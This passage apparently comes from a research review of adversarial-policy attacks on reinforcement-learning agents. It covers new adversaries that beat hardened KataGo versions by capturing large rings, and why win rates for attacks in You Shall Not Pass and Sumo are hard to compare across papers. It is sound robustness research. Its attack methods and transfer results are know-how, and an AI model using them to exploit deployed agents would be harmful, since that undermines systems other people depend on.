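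They also argue that maximizing the victim's worst-case result is not enough, because it may not lead to an equilibrium, and that a defence without an equilibrium has no robustness guarantee. This contradicts Liu and colleagues, who maximize that worst case and have the stronger argument. The policy with the best worst case is by definition the most robust. An equilibrium also requires the attacker's policy to be hard to exploit, which a developer has no reason to care about.

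The zero-sum condition limits PATROL more than the need for an equilibrium does. As in the earlier example, an opponent who forces draws can push a player below its equilibrium result when both players lose points for a draw. The inequality also doesn't cover third parties, because the equilibrium doesn't account for anyone else joining the game. Peng and colleagues tested PATROL in 2025 against their neutral agents, which belong to neither side, and it protected the victims only in the one-against-one, zero-sum case.

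### New attacks on hardened Go programs

Go provides the best evidence on whether retraining gives lasting protection, because the Go programs are far stronger players than the simulated wrestlers and their developers have tried to fix them. The first repair, the rule against passing too early, only led to the adversary that captures large rings of stones. KataGo's developers then added positions with such rings to its training.

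In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked that version and two others. One had been through repeated rounds in which the victim trained against the current adversary, then a new adversary trained against the victim. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

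| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-built ring positions | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of adversarial training | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood new ones, and most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on capturing a ring. In You Shall Not Pass, by contrast, retraining the runner at least forced the attacker to change its method. The hardened Go programs seem to have learned to recognize particular rings but not to judge whether a ring-shaped group is safe.

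The vision transformer's defeat also makes it unlikely that the convolutional network alone causes the weakness. The Go programs share self-play training, which rarely produces such rings of stones because neither player has learned to exploit them. Repeated adversarial training produces them, but only in the forms that the current adversary uses.

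## Why win rates from different papers are hard to compare

Win rates from different papers are hard to compare even in the game You Shall Not Pass, where nearly every paper on simulated robots reports a result against the same released runner. The first attack, in 2019, won 86% of games. The win rates reported for new attacks since 2021 have risen from 60% to 73%, 76%, 84% and 85%, but all are below the first attack's.

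*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023), the revised version of the IMAP paper, reports the 84% IMAP result as 83.91%. The table lists each published win rate in percent, what it measures, and what the attacker saw of the victim during training.

| Paper | Baseline attack | New attack | What the figure measures | What the attacker saw |
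|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 86 | | Best of 5 runs, 20 million steps | Match results |
| Wu and colleagues | just above 50 | 60 | Average of 8 runs, 20 million steps | Observations and actions |
| Guo and colleagues | 51 | 73 | Highest point of the average of 6 runs, 35 million steps | Rewards |
| Gong and colleagues | | 76 | Average of 5 runs | Rewards |
| Bui and colleagues | 56 | 58 and 67 | 1,000 matches after 35 million steps; no number of runs in the main text | Observations, actions and rewards |
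| Zheng and colleagues | 59.64 | 83.91 | Number of runs and steps not stated | The victim's state |
| Jiang and colleagues (ARCS) | 51 | 85 | Single figures without a spread | Observations, actions and rewards |

The baseline attack had a win rate between 50% and 60% in all five later papers that reran it, about 30 points below the figure that made it famous.

### Best run or average run

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the random starting states of training, to which reinforcement learning is very sensitive. Gleave and colleagues plotted the median of their five runs, with a shaded band from the worst to the best, but the 86% win rate comes from the best run.

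The supplement of Guo and colleagues shows that this explanation is probably right. Their six baseline runs peaked at an average of 51%, yet the strongest of the six adversaries beat the runner in 84 of 100 matches. So the 2019 result replicates if one also picks the best run. These figures imply that the other five runs averaged about 44%, slightly less than the 47% that Gleave and colleagues measured for the ordinary blocker.

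Training length seems to matter much less. Wu and colleagues stopped at 20 million steps because the win rates had levelled off, and the baseline did no better when Guo and colleagues trained it for 35 million steps.

Papers can report different win rates even for the same two trained agents. Bui and colleagues played the released blocker against the released runner 1,000 times, and the blocker won 38% of the matches. Gleave and colleagues got 47% with the same pair. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points over that many matches, so something in the two setups must differ, perhaps the software version or the way the agents turn their policies into actions. If results for the same two frozen networks can differ by nine points, a difference of a few points between two papers means very little.

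### Which gains survive

The evidence is strongest for the value-difference attack. Guo and colleagues compared it with the baseline run by run in You Shall Not Pass and found that its win rate was 24 points higher on average (p = 0.003). Other teams reran the attack and got win rates of 66% and 68%, somewhat below the original 73% but above every average for the baseline. Bui and colleagues ran both the attack and the baseline and found a gap of 12 points.

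The advantage nearly disappears if we compare only the best runs. The strongest of the six value-difference adversaries won 89% of its 100 matches and the strongest baseline adversary won 84% of its 100, a gap of about one standard error. The new objective seems to make good runs much more likely, but it doesn't seem to make the best run much better.

The gain that Wu and colleagues report is less certain. With one baseline run in six reaching 84% and an average of 51%, the standard deviation between baseline runs must be at least 16 points. An average over eight such runs has a standard error of about 6 points, so a ten-point gain is less than two standard errors, even before counting the variation in the new attack. The gain may be real, but eight runs are too few to establish it.

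Zheng and colleagues call this gain marginal, for a weaker reason. They compare the 60% that Wu and colleagues published with the 59% they measured for the baseline themselves. The gain should instead be measured against Wu and colleagues' own baseline, which scored about 50%. Zheng and colleagues also dismiss the 76% that Gong and colleagues reported by comparing it with their own 83.91%, but that gap of about eight points is no bigger than the disagreement over the two released agents.

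How much IMAP gains depends on whether its 83.91% is an average or the best of several runs. If it is an average, a typical IMAP run does as well as the best baseline run out of five or six, which, along with ARCS's, would be the largest improvement in the table. If it is the best of several runs, IMAP is no improvement on the 2019 result. The baseline's 59.64% in the same experiment looks like an average or a single run, since other teams' best baseline runs did far better. Zheng and colleagues presumably scored both attacks the same way, which favours reading the 83.91% as an average.

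The amount of training may also differ. Zheng and colleagues advise testers to use the rule that adjusts the exploration bonus only if they want the strongest possible attack, because otherwise the improvement isn't worth collecting eight times as many samples. The 83.91% win rate comes from a version that uses the rule, so that version may have trained for far more than the original baseline's 20 million steps.

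In this game, Bui and colleagues' imitator only matched the value-difference attack. They played 1,000 matches for each win rate, which measures one trained adversary precisely but doesn't show how another training run would have turned out.

Tuning probably also favours the new attacks. Gleave and colleagues left You Shall Not Pass out of their search for PPO settings, and later teams mostly kept those settings for the baseline. Wu and colleagues, however, tried out their distance measures and saliency methods in that game. Zheng and colleagues varied IMAP's balance between exploring the two players' states in the same game and describe 83.91% as the optimum, though they chose the type of exploration bonus from its results on other tasks.

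How researchers read a learning curve can also change the result. Guo and colleagues label their curves with the highest average reached during training. By that measure, their StarCraft II attack is 67 points ahead of the baseline, but its lead is 57 points in their run-by-run comparison.

### Is a steadier attack a better attack?

Wu and colleagues count lower variation between runs as a gain in itself, because training is expensive and an attacker with a steadier method doesn't have to keep retraining to find a lucky start. Zheng and colleagues argue instead that large variation hardly matters in practice, because an attacker can train several adversaries and keep the best.

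The average and the best win rate across training runs are each the right measure for attackers with different compute budgets. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, an attacker with enough compute for one run should expect to win about 73% of games with the value-difference attack and 51% with the baseline. An attacker who can train six times and keep the best result gets 89% with the value-difference attack and 84% with the baseline. The value-difference attack also took 20 hours per run, compared with 16 for the baseline, so six of its runs take as long as seven or eight baseline runs, which narrows the gap a little more.

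Someone who pays for matches, or risks detection with each one, is closer to the first case, while a developer testing an agent before release is closer to the second. The developer needs the strongest adversary because it gives the best lower bound on how exploitable the agent is. Running the baseline with half a dozen seeds is therefore much more useful to the developer than its average suggests.

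The variation between runs is also hard to compare across papers. Gleave et al., Wu et al. and Guo et al. all shade the area between their best and worst runs, but they used five, eight and six runs respectively. This band tends to widen as runs are added, even if the method is no less consistent.

### Wins, draws and changed rules

You Shall Not Pass has no draws, because the blocker wins whenever the runner fails to cross the line. The other games can end in draws, and the rules for draws differ between papers.

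To allow attacks without contact in Sumo, Gleave and colleagues changed the rules so that the adversary wins if its opponent falls without being touched. Guo and colleagues and Bui and colleagues kept the older rule, which counts such a fall as a draw.

Differences in how draws are counted could account for much of the disagreement about Sumo Humans. In Bui and colleagues' experiments, the baseline adversary won 22% of matches and drew another 39%, for a total of 61%. That is close to the 62% of matches that one of the 2019 adversaries won. But some of the draws may be matches in which the adversary fell over or time ran out, and the published figures don't separate these cases.

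In Kick and Defend, Guo and colleagues penalize a goalie that leaves its area and score the match as a draw. An attack trained to avoid losing can therefore have a high non-loss rate but a low win rate.

### The same few victims

The four MuJoCo games that Gleave and colleagues used have eleven released victims in total: one runner, three kickers, three humanoid sumo wrestlers and four ants. One team trained all eleven with the same algorithm. The runner is the only victim in You Shall Not Pass, so an attack that does well there has beaten a single network. Seven papers have now developed or tested attacks against that network.

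The best evidence on whether the results extend further is a transfer test that Guo and colleagues ran with the strongest of six adversaries for each attack. The table shows the percentage of 100 matches against each agent that the adversary won or drew, for the baseline and the value-difference attack.

| Game | Value difference, own victim | Value difference, other agent | Baseline, own victim | Baseline, other agent |
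|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 91 | 70 | 83 | 60 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 89 | 60 | 84 | 64 |
| Sumo Humans | 94 | 82 | 93 | 74 |
| Sumo Ants | 89 | 88 | 61 | 45 |
| StarCraft II | 98 | 92 | 64 | 58 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that their attack transfers slightly better than the baseline. That is fair across all five games together, but in You Shall Not Pass, the game that papers use most to rank attacks, the new attack's best adversary had no measurable advantage against a second runner. Both attacks' win rates fell by 20 points or more, and the baseline finished four points ahead, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

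Guo and colleagues describe the runner as a released agent, but Gleave and colleagues count only one released policy for the game, so it isn't clear which runner this was. The test agents were also closely related to the victims. Guo and colleagues point out that they differ only in settings and starting states, and that a different learning algorithm might change the result.

Another of their experiments suggests that more than one network has the weakness. An adversary trained only against a mediocre runner won 77% of its matches against the well-trained one, about as many as the average adversary trained directly against the well-trained runner. Perhaps self-play tends to produce runners with a similar weakness, in which case a high win rate is weaker evidence that an attack can find a particular victim's flaws.

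### What a fair comparison would need

A benchmark for You Shall Not Pass would first need more victims. Casper and colleagues trained 20 separate football agents for their white-box attack, and the benchmark could do the same with runners, training some with other algorithms. Each attack would face every runner under one set of rules, with wins, draws and losses reported separately. The ordinary blocker should play in the same setup, so that readers could immediately see a nine-point disagreement like the one described above.

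The attacks also need the same total amount of computing, counting everything they train. ARCS uses 16 short training runs to find its reward function before the main run, so the baseline should get that much extra computing to run more seeds. Each method should also get the same number of tuning trials, on games or victims that don't appear in the final test.

Researchers should report the average, spread and best result across all training runs. They should score the best run again on fresh matches, because the run that looks best in one batch has often been a little lucky there. If the standard deviation between runs is 16 percentage points, an experiment needs about 40 runs of each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, but only seven runs of each for a difference of 24 points.

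Each baseline run takes about eight hours on four processor cores, so 80 runs per victim would take only a little over three days on a 32-core server.
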